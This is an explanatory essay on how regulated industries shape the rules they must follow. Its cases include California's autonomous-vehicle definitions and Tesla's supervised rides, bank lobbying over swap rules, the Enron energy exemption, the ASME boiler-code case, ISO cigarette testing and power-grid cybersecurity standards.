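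| California DMV's newer testing rules | "capable or designed with the goal of" Levels 3 to 5 | Yes, if its maker intends it to manage without the engineer |
| California DMV's definition for vehicles in public service | "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person" | Open to the 2016 argument |

The testing rules address Uber's argument directly, because Uber did intend its cars to drive themselves one day. The definition for vehicles in public service is still worded almost the same as the 2012 statute.

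A ride service that uses Level 2 cars falls outside two California permit systems. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses companies that carry paying passengers, and issues its autonomous vehicle permits only to companies that hold the matching DMV permit. Commission staff explained in the *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Policies, Processes, and Rules* that Level 2 cars are neither eligible for a DMV permit nor required to have one, so they fall outside the commission's programme as well. The commission had no rules on how ride-hailing and chauffeur drivers should use driver assistance, and did not explicitly forbid it.

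In April 2026 the California DMV adopted rules that expanded safety and oversight requirements for all autonomous vehicles, as Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026) reported. The rules also opened the state to self-driving trucks like those Otto had built. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* described an earlier draft, under which companies would submit a safety case, a structured argument that their vehicles are safe, for the department to review. They would also report system failures monthly while testing driverless vehicles and quarterly once the vehicles were in service.

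Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, holds these permits. It filed a request with the utilities commission in January 2026 and added to it in May, and the commission approved it, effective August 14 (CPUC, 2026). Permits also let officials act quickly when something goes wrong. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported in November that the DMV had ordered the company off the state's freeways. Waymo said the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

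### Tesla's supervised rides

Tesla carries paying passengers in California in cars that run its driver assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), with a driver at the wheel. Pat Tsen, a senior official at the utilities commission, said in 2026 that Tesla lacks the permit it would need for a true robotaxi service. Gizmodo reported that regulators treat the service more like a chauffeured car, and that Tesla therefore does not have to file the safety and driving data required of the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox.

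Uber and Tesla both argued that a human monitor kept their cars outside the autonomous vehicle rules. The DMV rejected Uber's argument in 2016, but in 2026 the regulators agree that the rules do not cover Tesla's service, which openly uses the exemption for driver aids. Whether that exemption has also become a loophole depends on what lawmakers wanted the permit system to do. Tesla's service defeats the system's purpose if they wanted the state to check any company that puts the public in cars driven mostly by software, but not if they wanted it to check cars that drive with no one watching. The examples in the 2012 list, such as blind spot assistance and parking aids, suggest that lawmakers were not thinking about taxi services.

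On August 28, 2025, the commission announced that it had opened a new proceeding on the problem (CPUC, 2025). It asked companies to what extent drivers should use Level 2 systems in passenger service, what training they should have, and whether they should get a passenger's consent first. It also asked how these systems might increase the risks to passengers and the public.

Electrek (2025) reported that Tesla and Waymo took opposite sides, and that Tesla's filings described its system's capabilities differently than its chief executive, Elon Musk, had in public. Otto had similarly advertised a truck with no human operator and then told officials that an engineer was monitoring it. This is not necessarily dishonest, since a company can hope that its system will soon drive alone and truthfully say that it cannot yet. But a regulator who reads only the filings will not learn how customers understand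 the product.

Waymo (2026), as quoted in Tesla's reply, wanted companies to notify passengers and obtain their consent before any trip in a Level 2 car, and to stop marketing such rides as "driverless," "self-driving" or "robotaxi". It did not ask the commission to ban supervised services. Waymo had also proposed quarterly reports. Uber, which had told California ten years earlier that its own cars were not autonomous, had proposed a rule against misleading names for cars that are not autonomous.

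In its February 2026 reply, Tesla (2026) quoted the statute's exclusion and agreed with the ride-hailing company Lyft that Level 2 vehicles should stay outside the commission's autonomous vehicle programmes. Tesla supported telling passengers in advance, which it said its app already did, and said drivers should respect a request for manual driving. It opposed asking for consent again before the driver switches the system on. It pointed out that under J3016 the driver decides when to use a Level 2 system. It added that consent could be hard to obtain from some passengers with disabilities or limited English, and could create confusion about liability.

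Tesla argued that a new rule on names would be redundant because California already has several laws against misleading advertising. The DMV has used its powers over advertising, and Insurance Journal reported in a headline that Tesla had avoided a halt to its California sales over its Autopilot marketing. Officials elsewhere went further on the name. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, reported that the company now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. It has kept the old name in the United States.

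Tesla also argued that a rule on names would exceed the commission's authority over autonomous vehicles. On this argument, cars that fall outside the definition of an autonomous vehicle would be exempt from both the permit requirement and any new rule made under the same programme. The commission can still regulate Tesla as a licensed passenger carrier, whatever its cars can do. Tesla accepted this when it said it would not oppose reasonable rules on driver training and passenger notice in a separate proceeding.

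The arguments against regulating Level 2 services as if they were robotaxis are stronger than the arguments against having any new rules. Ford and General Motors sell Level 2 systems to ordinary buyers, so a full permit requirement could apply to a ride-hailing driver who switches on a lane-centring feature. Human drivers also have advantages. During a San Francisco power cut on December 20, 2025, Waymo's driverless cars stopped in traffic lanes and intersections while they waited for remote staff to help. Tesla said its cars, which had human drivers, completed every ride that day.

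The main problem with the present arrangement is missing data. Tesla, citing its own safety report, told the commission that a driver using its system is seven times less likely to have an accident. The commission doesn't receive from Tesla the data it gets from permit holders, so it has less to check that figure against. Quarterly reports would help, and wouldn't require anyone to decide whether the cars are autonomous. Waymo has a commercial interest in making a competitor carry the same burdens, which is a reason to examine its proposals carefully but not to reject them.

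In June 2025, Tesla began a service in Austin, Texas, that it described as autonomous. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put Tesla's robotaxi fleet at one million miles of unsupervised driving, about 200 million behind Waymo. If Tesla removed the drivers from its California cars, it would need permits from both the DMV and the utilities commission. Until then, the DMV's definition of testing could arguably cover the cars already on the road, if officials considered what Tesla is designing its software to become. The utilities commission has so far judged the cars by what they do today.

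The commission had not closed the gap by the autumn of 2026. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a commissioner's proposal dated September 4, covered matters such as airport service, permit reinstatement and vehicles without steering wheels, but contained nothing on Level 2 services. Baker left the proceeding open, but named the transport of unaccompanied minors as the only issue remaining in the proceeding's first stage.

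A 2020 decision by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) requires autonomous services to be available only "to be chartered by adults 18 years and older". In March 2026, branches of the Service Employees International Union filed a complaint that Waymo had carried children on their own. The CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner's Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026) records that Waymo admits carrying unaccompanied minors but denies breaking the rule, arguing that the decision limits who may charter a ride, not who may travel in the car. Waymo also accused the union's own members who drive for ride-hailing companies of carrying minors against the rules. The union wants fines and a suspension of Waymo's permit. Under the schedule set in August, the last briefs are due on December 23, 2026.

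## Derivatives rules written with banks and energy traders

The evidence is better for financial derivatives than for California's self-driving car law. Reporters obtained a bank's draft of a bill and Senate investigators collected traders' records and emails, whereas no published draft shows who put "monitoring" into the California law.

An airline that fears higher fuel prices can protect itself with a swap, a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on a price or rate. The airline makes fixed payments and receives payments that rise with the price of fuel. The other party is usually a swap dealer, often a large bank, which earns money on each trade. If the dealer fails, its clients lose their protection. In 2008 the insurer AIG nearly failed after selling credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, on mortgage-backed bonds without setting aside enough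 for losses. The rescue cost $182 billion.

Congress barred most regulation of derivatives in 2000 but reversed itself in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The act required dealers to report their swaps, back them with collateral, and send standard ones through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) became the main regulator.

### Citigroup and the push-out rule

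Section 716 of Dodd-Frank aimed to keep risky swaps out of banks that hold insured deposits. A bank that dealt in them would lose federal assistance, such as emergency loans from the Federal Reserve, unless it "pushed out" the swaps to another company in the same group, such as its securities broker-dealer. The section covered most swaps on shares and physical commodities, and credit default swaps that did not go through a clearing house. Interest rate and currency swaps, which make up most of the big banks' swap business, could stay in the bank. So could swaps that hedged the bank's own risks.

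Republicans on a House committee first proposed to repeal the section. They decided that this went too far and asked Citigroup to help draft a narrower bill, according to *Bank Lobbyists Help Write Financial Bills* (2013), in which the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform summarized reporting by the New York Times. About 70 of the bill's 85 lines reflected Citigroup's recommendations. Two paragraphs matched a draft by Citigroup and two other large banks, except that lawmakers had made two words plural, as NHPR's *When Lobbyists Literally Write The Bill* noted. Lobbyists don't have to disclose the drafts they give to lawmakers, so the public learned about this one only because reporters got hold of it.

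The House passed the bill by 292 votes to 122 in October 2013. In December 2014 Congress put the same language into a large spending bill, which President Obama signed. The new text kept the push-out requirement only for swaps based on asset-backed securities (bonds backed by pools of loans), and exempted even those if the bank used them for hedging.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Perspectives on the Swaps Push-Out Rule* (2017) that the amended section had caused four banks to push out swaps with a notional value of about $265 billion by September 2016. Notional value is the sum used to calculate a swap's payments, not the money at risk. The original section would have affected 11 banks and about $10.5 trillion of swaps. The amendment therefore removed about 97% of the notional value the rule would have covered.

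Howard (2015), Citigroup's deputy general counsel, defended the change in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Elijah Cummings. He argued that splitting swaps among several companies would make a failing bank harder to wind up, and that other parts of Dodd-Frank already reduced the same risks. He also expected clients to pay more. If a client owes a bank $3 million on one swap and the bank owes the client $2 million on another, the client needs to post collateral for only $1 million when both swaps are with the same company, but for $3 million when they are with different ones.

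Others besides Citigroup disliked the section. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, doubted that it made banking groups safer. Barney Frank, after whom the act is named, told the House in 2012, "I never myself thought that it made a great deal of sense," but said the Senate had needed 60 votes. Citigroup said in a May 2013 statement that it had taken "a lead role" in working with Congress on the change.

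Howard also denied that the change was rushed. He listed committee and House votes going back to 2012, but no separate Senate vote on the text before it appeared in the spending bill. Sheila Bair, a former head of the agency that insures bank deposits, called the result a "classic backroom deal", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

Representative Daniel Kildee voted for the bill in committee, then against it on the House floor after learning who had drafted it. He told NHPR that members might have looked more closely had they known. Nick Allard, a veteran lobbyist, replied that the source of the words doesn't matter, because the members who propose and pass a bill are responsible for it. Allard is right about responsibility, but a busy legislator who knows that a bank wrote a clause has good reason to check that clause first.

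Section 716 also shows what can go wrong when lawmakers draft without experts. Howard says that Congress added it to Dodd-Frank at the last minute, with little debate. Because of an error in the text, the section treated foreign and domestic banks differently. The Federal Reserve tried to treat them equally, but Risk.net's *Swap push-out law correction still needed despite Fed fix* reported that banks still wanted Congress to correct the law. Haste may have contributed to the error as much as the lack of experts, but lawyers for the affected banks would probably have spotted it in a draft.

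It is less clear whether the public lost much from the rollback. Banks and their clients, who disliked the rule, told GAO that moving swaps to affiliates raised their costs and could increase their risks. But GAO also checked the banks' finances and found that the 11 banks the original section would have affected had enough resources to support their swap risks. This was in September 2016, however, when the banks were not facing a crisis.

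In *The Swaps Pushout Rule*, Crawford and Karpoff argue that it hardly matters which company in a group holds the swaps. They think critics misjudged the stakes, including Senator Warren, who had warned that taxpayers would again have to bail out big banks. If one subsidiary fails while the group is sound, the parent will rescue it. If the whole group fails, regulators plan to wind up only the parent company and keep the subsidiaries running, so that the parent's shareholders and long-term lenders bear the losses. The argument holds only if the plan works, but the original section would not have made it work better.

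They think the banks mainly wanted to hold less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. In their simplified example, a banking group sells a swap that protects the buyer for ten years against a company's default on $10 million of bonds. If the bank holds the swap, it needs up to $1.5 million of capital, or 15%. A broker-dealer would normally need $2.5 million, or 25%, but the largest firms are allowed to use their own risk models, which might cut that by 40%, to $1.5 million.

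The two charges differ once the market moves. Suppose that after a year the same protection costs $175,000 a quarter. The group is committed for nine more years to a price that is $50,000 a quarter too low, a loss with a present value of about $1.4 million at a 5% discount rate. It may have to post collateral for that amount. Under a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission had proposed, a broker-dealer would have to deduct the collateral from its capital in full, while a bank would not.

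Citigroup had an extra reason to take the lead. The credit rating agency Moody's rated Citigroup's broker-dealer three notches below its bank, and clients tend to demand more collateral from a lower-rated company. If this explanation is right, the banks wanted cheaper funding for their swaps, which regulators could address through capital rules whatever happened to section 716.

Howard points out that the amended section still covers the kind of swap that collapsed in the financial crisis. But he says that the market for these swaps has been very small since then, and that Citigroup does no material business in it. The rule that survived therefore cost Citigroup very little.

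### The footnote on guarantees

Dodd-Frank's swap rules would achieve little if a New York bank could avoid them by booking the same trades in London, where AIG had made the trades that ruined it. In 2009 a Republican congressman proposed to exempt banks' overseas operations. Levinson (2015) reports in *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation* that Barney Frank asked Gary Gensler, the CFTC's chairman and a former partner at Goldman Sachs, to draft an alternative. Gensler and his staff wrote 17 words that seemed to exempt activities abroad unless they had a "direct and significant" connection with, or effect on, American commerce. The Republican congressman backed off. A year later, a CFTC lawyer announced that the agency's own wording gave it worldwide reach over American banks.

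Greenberger (2018), in *Too Big to Fail U.S. Banks' Regulatory Alchemy*, credits the provision to Senate drafters, who added it in June 2010, days after the Supreme Court ruled that Congress must say clearly when a law applies abroad. The two accounts may describe different stages of the same text. The provision's anti-evasion clause covers foreign swaps that break any CFTC rules against evading the act.

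In July 2013 the CFTC issued guidance on which foreign trades it would regulate. A bank's foreign affiliate came under the full set of swap rules if its American parent guaranteed its swaps. Gensler thought this would cover all of the banks' global trading, because virtually every contract then carried such a guarantee. But the guidance had 662 footnotes, and Greenberger traces a gap in the rules to number 563, which let a dealer rely on a written declaration that no American company guaranteed the swap. Levinson describes a footnote under which only "explicit" promises of support counted as guarantees. By either account, a bank could take an affiliate out of most of the rules by changing its contracts.

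Thirteen global banks had hired Edward Rosen, a derivatives lawyer, to fight the CFTC's claim to worldwide jurisdiction. They first pointed to a footnote in an early draft that mentioned foreign "branches" but not "affiliates", and Gensler rejected their argument. According to Levinson, they then pressed for a narrow definition of "guarantee". A former bank official recalled that in 2012 Rosen asked his clients, "What happens if you just stop guaranteeing these transactions?" Rosen told Levinson that the idea came up only after the CFTC had published the final guidance.

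The agency chose the test and the banks lobbied to narrow it, but Levinson does not report a bank draft that contains the footnote. The banks' aims are better documented for the definition of a swap execution facility, a new kind of platform that Dodd-Frank allowed as an alternative to exchanges for trading swaps. Axios' *How Wall Street banks fought to keep control* (2024) quotes a 2010 JPMorgan email that made it a strategic objective to keep these platforms "as different from exchanges as possible". The email is good evidence of what the bank wanted, but it does not show that regulators used the bank's words.

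The dealers' trade association, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), gave its members a standard letter on August 19, 2013, within weeks of the guidance. A party could tick a box in the letter to declare that its swaps had no American guarantee. By mid-2014 the five biggest American banks had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts, according to an estimate by a derivatives lawyer whom Levinson quotes. JPMorgan told one hedge fund to sign or find another bank.

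American banks' monthly trading with other dealers in euro interest rate swaps fell from over $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion by August 2014. The banks were trading as much as before, but their London affiliates' trades now appeared in the data as European. These figures start six months before the guidance, so the removal of guarantees may not explain the whole drop.

The banks said they had little choice, because European trading venues were shutting them out to avoid the CFTC's jurisdiction and foreign clients were threatening to leave. Responding to press reports in a blog post, *A decent weekend. Not much going on…*, ISDA said that foreign regulators would still supervise the trades, under rules that differed little from US rules on clearing, reporting and collateral. Greenberger answers that most other large economies had been slow to adopt such rules.

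Regulating an unguaranteed affiliate less would make sense if its parent would let it fail, since its losses would then stay in London. But the CFTC conceded in its guidance that a parent might feel compelled to rescue an affiliate even without a guarantee, to protect its own reputation. Clients also seem to have thought a rescue was possible, since Levinson reports that the prices they paid barely changed when they lost their guarantees. Big banks may also have had enough bargaining power to refuse them a discount.

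Greenberger considers the practice an obvious evasion of the act, especially when staff in the United States arranged and executed a trade that the bank then assigned to a foreign affiliate. Rosen said the banks had followed the law and the agency's stated policy. He had a point, since the guidance made the guarantee the test. To use the anti-evasion clause, the CFTC would have had to pursue banks for relying on a distinction it had drawn.

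When an industry group challenged the CFTC's guidance, a federal judge held that the act applied abroad whenever its conditions were met, and that the agency could decide individual cases. But in 2014 the CFTC only gathered facts. A senior official there told a trade magazine that there was no formal investigation. American Banker's *Bank Moves to Avoid Overseas Swap Rules Watched by Treasury* reported that the agency wrote to the five largest banks in July to ask for information.

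In May 2016 the CFTC completed its first new rule, which dealt with collateral for swaps that do not go through a clearing house. It covered any foreign swap dealer whose results an American parent includes in its consolidated accounts, with or without a guarantee. This test is much harder to avoid than one based on guarantees, which a bank can quickly remove from its contracts. To escape the new rule, a bank would have to give up financial control of the affiliate.

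The agency later weakened the rule by letting affiliates instead follow European or Japanese collateral requirements, which Greenberger regards as much laxer. An October 2016 proposal would have closed the gap for the other swap rules as well. The CFTC had not completed it when Greenberger wrote in June 2018, and he expected it never would under President Trump.

### Enron and the energy exemption

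The lawyer Kenneth Raisler wrote to the CFTC for JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America during the cross-border dispute. Twenty years earlier, he had represented energy companies before the same agency. In 1993 nine companies calling themselves the Energy Group asked the CFTC to exempt energy contracts. The CFTC agreed and, according to a 2003 U.S. Senate staff report, gave up its power to act against fraud in these contracts.

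The agency's acting chairman, William Albrecht, said that the CFTC "does not and cannot supervise this market". Raisler similarly told Congress that because the agency lacked the staff and expertise, keeping its power over fraud would give a misleading impression of its abilities. A regulator's ignorance is usually a reason to let industry help write the rules, but here it became a reason to have almost none.

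Sheila Bair, then a CFTC commissioner, dissented. The majority had reasoned that large, sophisticated traders did not need protection. Bair pointed out that about 98% of users of the regulated futures exchanges would meet the same standard. She wanted the agency to decide, rule by rule, which requirements to lift. A bill to restore the agency's power over fraud got no further than a House subcommittee.

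The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 went further and wrote energy exemptions into the statute. Section 2(h)(3) freed energy and metals contracts from most CFTC oversight if large traders made them on an electronic platform. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007) states that Congress added the provision "at the request of Enron and others", but this does not show who drafted it.

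The nickname "Enron loophole" for section 2(h)(3) is a little misleading. Enron was the counterparty to every trade on its own platform, Enron Online, and a different clause, section 2(h)(1), exempted platforms of that kind. Enron collapsed in 2001, and the main user of the loophole was the Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), where many traders could deal with each other much as they did on the regulated New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX).

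Section 2(g), another provision that Enron and others asked for, removed individually negotiated energy swaps from the law altogether, but section 2(h)(1) kept the bans on fraud and manipulation for much the same trades. The subcommittee could not tell which section took precedence.

In 2006 section 2(h)(3) allowed the hedge fund Amaranth to avoid limits on its natural gas trading. Amaranth was betting that gas for winter delivery would rise in price relative to gas for summer. NYMEX reviewed any trader who held more than 12,000 gas contracts for a single month, and Amaranth at times held as many as 100,000, equal to about 5% of the gas the United States uses in a year. In August NYMEX ordered it to reduce its positions in two contracts that were about to expire. Amaranth moved them to ICE, which had no limits, and within days it was adding to them. When its lead trader predicted that the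 CFTC would ask about a price spike, another trader reminded him that most of the deals were swaps on ICE, and wrote, "Until they monitor swaps no big deal."

Amaranth lost more than $2 billion in a few weeks and collapsed that September. Some observers thought this showed the market working, since a reckless trader had ruined itself. The subcommittee disagreed because utilities had paid inflated prices for winter gas even though supplies were plentiful all summer, and some had passed the cost on to households.

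The exemption explains only part of what happened. Amaranth also held up to 40% of NYMEX's contracts for that winter, and NYMEX, which had full powers over its traders, stepped in only when contracts were close to expiry. Rules for ICE would have stopped Amaranth from moving its positions there in August, but they might not have stopped it from building them up.

The subcommittee had asked Congress to regulate ICE in June 2006, before the collapse, and Congress had done nothing. It acted in the 2008 Farm Bill, which became law on May 22 over the President's veto, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Energy Derivatives*. *The Enron Loophole* (Jickling, 2008) explains that the new test was whether a contract helps to set prices elsewhere. A contract might qualify, for example, if its settlement price was linked to a regulated exchange's contract or if people used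 it as a reference in other deals. Once the CFTC found that a contract met the test, the platform had to monitor trading, limit speculators' positions and publish prices.

The Farm Bill did not cover swaps that two parties negotiate privately. The argument for regulating ICE was that the same traders used it and NYMEX, and Jickling noted that this argument seemed to apply to those swaps too. Congress did not address them until Dodd-Frank two years later.

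### How the three cases differ

The 2013 House bill was an open rollback rather than a loophole. Although its authorship was hidden, anyone who read it could see which swaps it would free from section 716, and people who thought the change was a mistake could say so and vote against it.

Readers of the CFTC's guidance could also see that affiliates without a guarantee would face lighter rules, but not how many such affiliates there would be. Almost every swap had a guarantee in July 2013, so the exclusion covered next to nothing, and a reviewer who checked the definition against existing contracts would have found little wrong with it. It would have been more useful to check how cheaply a bank could rewrite its contracts to qualify.

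Congress likewise could not have foreseen in 2000 what the energy exemption would cover, because the exchange-like market for energy swaps developed only after the law passed. Congress had openly exempted deals between sophisticated traders. The exemption became a loophole once traders could use it to avoid the limits on an exchange that Congress still wanted to regulate.

Of the three cases, section 716 has the strongest evidence of authorship but the weakest evidence of harm. Amaranth did far more visible damage, but the Senate investigators do not suggest that it had asked for the exemption. The guarantee footnote comes closest to what critics of insider drafting fear, because the same banks lobbied over the definition and then used the gap. Recollections of a 2012 conference call differ on whether the banks planned this before the text was final.

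## Technical standards written by the firms that must meet them

Engineers from the regulated firms often write the text of technical standards in committee, and officials may adopt it unchanged. Banks, by contrast, had to persuade Congress or the CFTC to accept their wording.

### How a standards committee works

A technical standard describes how to build, measure or test something. Private bodies publish most of them. One is the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit that had more than 90,000 members and over 400 codes when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* in 1982. It employed full-time staff, but volunteers from industry and government did much of the work. A volunteer's employer usually pays for the time and travel. A firm whose product depends on a standard has good reason to send someone, but a small charity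 may not be able to afford it.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has one member per country, a national standards institute that may join any committee and vote there. An industry usually asks for a new standard, a working group of experts drafts it, and the committee debates each country's position. ISO aims for consensus, meaning that no important party keeps up its opposition on a major point, though some may still disagree. The final draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Each country has one vote, but a multinational company may have employees in several delegations.

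A standard is voluntary until a government gives it legal force. By 1982, 46 American states had adopted ASME's boiler code. A European directive on tobacco names the ISO tests that manufacturers must use, and California's self-driving car rules refer to the SAE levels. European regulators presume that a product meeting a harmonised standard also meets the law's matching requirements, and the EU's AI Act uses the same approach. A regulator can also approve a private body's standard and fine companies that break it, as happens with the American power grid.

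The committee that writes a standard usually also answers questions about what it means, so an insider can influence a rule long after it is drafted.

### A boiler code used against a rival

A heating boiler that runs low on water can overheat or explode. ASME's code required every heating boiler to have a device that shuts off the fuel by the time the water falls to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades with a float that sank with the water. In the mid-1960s Hydrolevel began selling a fixed probe, with a short delay so that the fuel would not cut out when surging and bubbling water briefly uncovered the probe at a safe water level.

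In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, a longtime M&M customer, switched to Hydrolevel. John James, a vice president of M&M, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that wrote and interpreted this part of the code. He and other M&M officials met its chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at a boiler insurance company. James and Hardin then drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. Another M&M vice president signed it.

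ASME's staff followed routine and sent the letter to Hardin. A subcommittee chairman could answer alone if he called the answer "unofficial", so Hardin himself answered a question he had helped write. He said that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would not fall to a dangerous level. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on ASME letterhead.

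The reply was misleading because safety also depends on where the device sits. If the water falls one centimetre a minute and the delay lasts 30 seconds, a probe one centimetre above the lowest safe level would still cut off the fuel in time. M&M nevertheless told its salesmen to say Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

By the time Hydrolevel demanded a correction in 1972, James had become the subcommittee's chairman. The main committee wrote back that the code did not prohibit time delays, but added a warning that James had suggested. Customers remained wary. After a newspaper article in 1974, ASME investigated and concluded that its officials had behaved properly. James's part in the first letter became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

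The companies behind the scheme settled for $800,000 in total. ASME went to trial and lost, though an appeals court found the first award of about $7.5 million excessive. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability by six votes to three. It held that a standards body is liable under competition law when its officers act with "apparent authority", even if the body neither approved the act nor benefited from it. Officers have apparent authority when outsiders have reason to think they speak for the body. The majority reasoned that a standards body could otherwise protect itself by deliberately remaining ignorant of what its officers were doing.

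Justice Powell, dissenting, wrote that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone. He feared ASME would stop answering them, and thought no association could fully protect itself from a dishonest member. But ASME had already begun to publish its answers, and had found and corrected some technical mistakes as a result.

The evidence about who supplied the words is unusually good because James testified. M&M kept out a competitor by using a weakness in ASME's procedure, which let one officer speak for the whole society without review. The code itself contained no loophole, so the case is closer to Stigler's barriers to entry than to an escape clause. M&M seems to have valued this kind of influence. In 1973 one of its executives recommended keeping James because of his skill in getting code-making bodies to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products", and linked this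 to a market share above 70%. The executive was making the case for a colleague's job, so he may have exaggerated.

### The cigarette test

Laboratories measure the tar and nicotine in cigarette smoke with a machine. Under the standard ISO settings, it takes one two-second, 35-millilitre puff a minute, according to *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products*.

Many filters have tiny holes. When the machine draws on the cigarette, fresh air enters through the holes and dilutes the smoke, which lowers the reading. A smoker's lips and fingers cover some of the holes. Smokers who get too little nicotine can also take bigger or more frequent puffs.

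If half of each puff on the machine is air from the holes, the machine draws 17.5 millilitres of undiluted smoke a minute. A smoker who covers all the holes and takes a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds draws 110 millilitres a minute, about six times as much. The difference over a whole cigarette would be smaller, because the smoker's cigarette burns down faster.

Tobacco companies strongly influenced the test. Apart from two people from the committee's secretariat, only seven of the 52 people at a 1995 meeting of the ISO tobacco committee said they represented a national standards institute. CORESTA, a research association that tobacco companies dominate, did most of the technical work. In a 1993 letter, a Philip Morris employee wrote that the industry controlled CORESTA completely and made up about 80% of the ISO committee. He advised doing the technical work in CORESTA and then having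 ISO endorse it. The letter became public through American lawsuits.

Baker (2014), in *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, written in 2001, replied to critics who had relied on these documents. He pointed out that the first machine standard came from the US Federal Trade Commission in 1966. CORESTA published a similar one in 1969, and ISO combined several countries' versions in 1991. So the industry did not invent the basic method, though it did much of the work on the international version.

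A dispute between two tobacco companies shows that they understood the problem with ventilation holes. In the early 1980s British American Tobacco sold a cigarette called Barclay, whose filter let in air through four channels along its edge. A smoking machine measured 1 milligram of tar from it, but 5 milligrams when the channels were blocked. Philip Morris objected that the test method did not suit this design. British American Tobacco replied that every ventilated cigarette gave smokers more tar than the machine measured. After arguing at ISO meetings in three countries, the companies agreed in 1989 that CORESTA would develop a new method for Barclay's type of filter that left the readings of ordinary ventilated cigarettes unchanged. Competitors on a committee may stop one firm from gaining an unfair advantage, but they have little reason to fix a flaw in the standard that benefits all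 of them.

The best evidence of intent is a 1993 memo by a Philip Morris manager about a different part of the test. A Marlboro sold in Europe measured about 15.5 milligrams of tar, and a European limit of 15 was due to take effect. The manager wrote that the company had known of the limit since 1988 and had organised a three-year effort to harmonise the world's test methods. The new ISO method lowered the reading to about 14.5, and the manager noted that the cigarette itself had not changed. Harmonisation also had a legitimate purpose, since Baker reports that differences between national methods had changed tar readings by about 10%. But the memo shows that the company saw the revision as a way to meet the limit.

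Baker's main defence is that the test was designed to compare cigarettes under identical conditions, as the Federal Trade Commission had said in 1967, and not to predict what a smoker inhales. If so, lawmakers were wrong to use it to set health limits. That criticism is fair, but Barclay shows that the test could also be unreliable for comparisons. A cigarette that measured 1 milligram of tar on the machine might give a smoker more tar than one that measured 3.

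Baker also argued that smokers who switch to low-tar cigarettes make up only part of the difference, at least in the short term, and so do take in less. Even if this is right, the European limits, which appear to cap what smokers take in, apply only to the amounts measured by the ISO test. These may be at most 10 milligrams of tar, 1 of nicotine and 10 of carbon monoxide per cigarette.

In 2018 a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking asked the country's product safety authority to enforce the EU's cigarette emission limits using a more realistic test. The authority refused, saying the directive required it to use the ISO method. In *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the method was valid and binding on manufacturers, but that it did not bind the general public because the EU had not published it in its Official Journal.

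A Rotterdam court then sided with the foundation. According to the law firm Blenheim (2022), it found that the ISO method did not comply with the directive and that manufacturers had deliberately added holes in anticipation of the test. NL Times' *Cigarette sales do not comply with Dutch law* (2022) reported that smokers who block the holes completely are likely to inhale 2 to 20 times the legal limit. Twenty times the tar limit would be 200 milligrams, which seems too much for one cigarette. The higher figure probably compares two readings of the same brand.

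The foundation lost the next stage of the dispute. In *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the foundation could not insist on another method. The court explained in a press release that this was because the foundation had had access to the ISO standards, which it had read for the case. The foundation had spent eight years on the dispute, against the Dutch authorities and companies including Philip Morris and British American Tobacco, which Génération Sans Tabac's *Cigarette emissions* lists among its opponents.

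According to Eunews (2026), the ruling also means that when the EU requires the use of international standards to protect health, it must pay to give people free access to them. CEN and CENELEC (2026), two European standards bodies, welcomed the judgment and noted that it left their copyright intact. Free access would let outsiders spot a gap like this one sooner, but they would still have to persuade someone to close it.

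TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), an account from the losing side, says that cigarettes give off two to three times as much of the three substances in actual use as in the ISO test. A Dutch appeals tribunal has yet to make the final decision, but TabakNee expects that only a change in European law will make a difference. In 2018 ISO published a better test, the "Intense" method, which blocks all the holes and uses the 55-millilitre puffs in the example above. If the limits stayed the same, switching to it might make many or all of the filter cigarettes on sale illegal, which would be awkward for lawmakers.

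### Power companies that judged their own assets

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) the power to approve mandatory cybersecurity standards for the American power grid, as FERC's *Cyber and Grid Security* explains. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts the standards through a process in which power companies help write them and vote on them. FERC can approve the result or order NERC to address a specific problem, and NERC must then put the change through the same process.

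In January 2008 FERC approved the first eight standards. Under the first, CIP-002, each company devised its own "risk-based assessment" and used it to list its critical assets, such as power plants, substations and control centres, and then the computers essential to those assets. The other seven, on matters such as staff training and recovery plans, protected only the computers on that list. A company that found no critical assets therefore had very little left to do.

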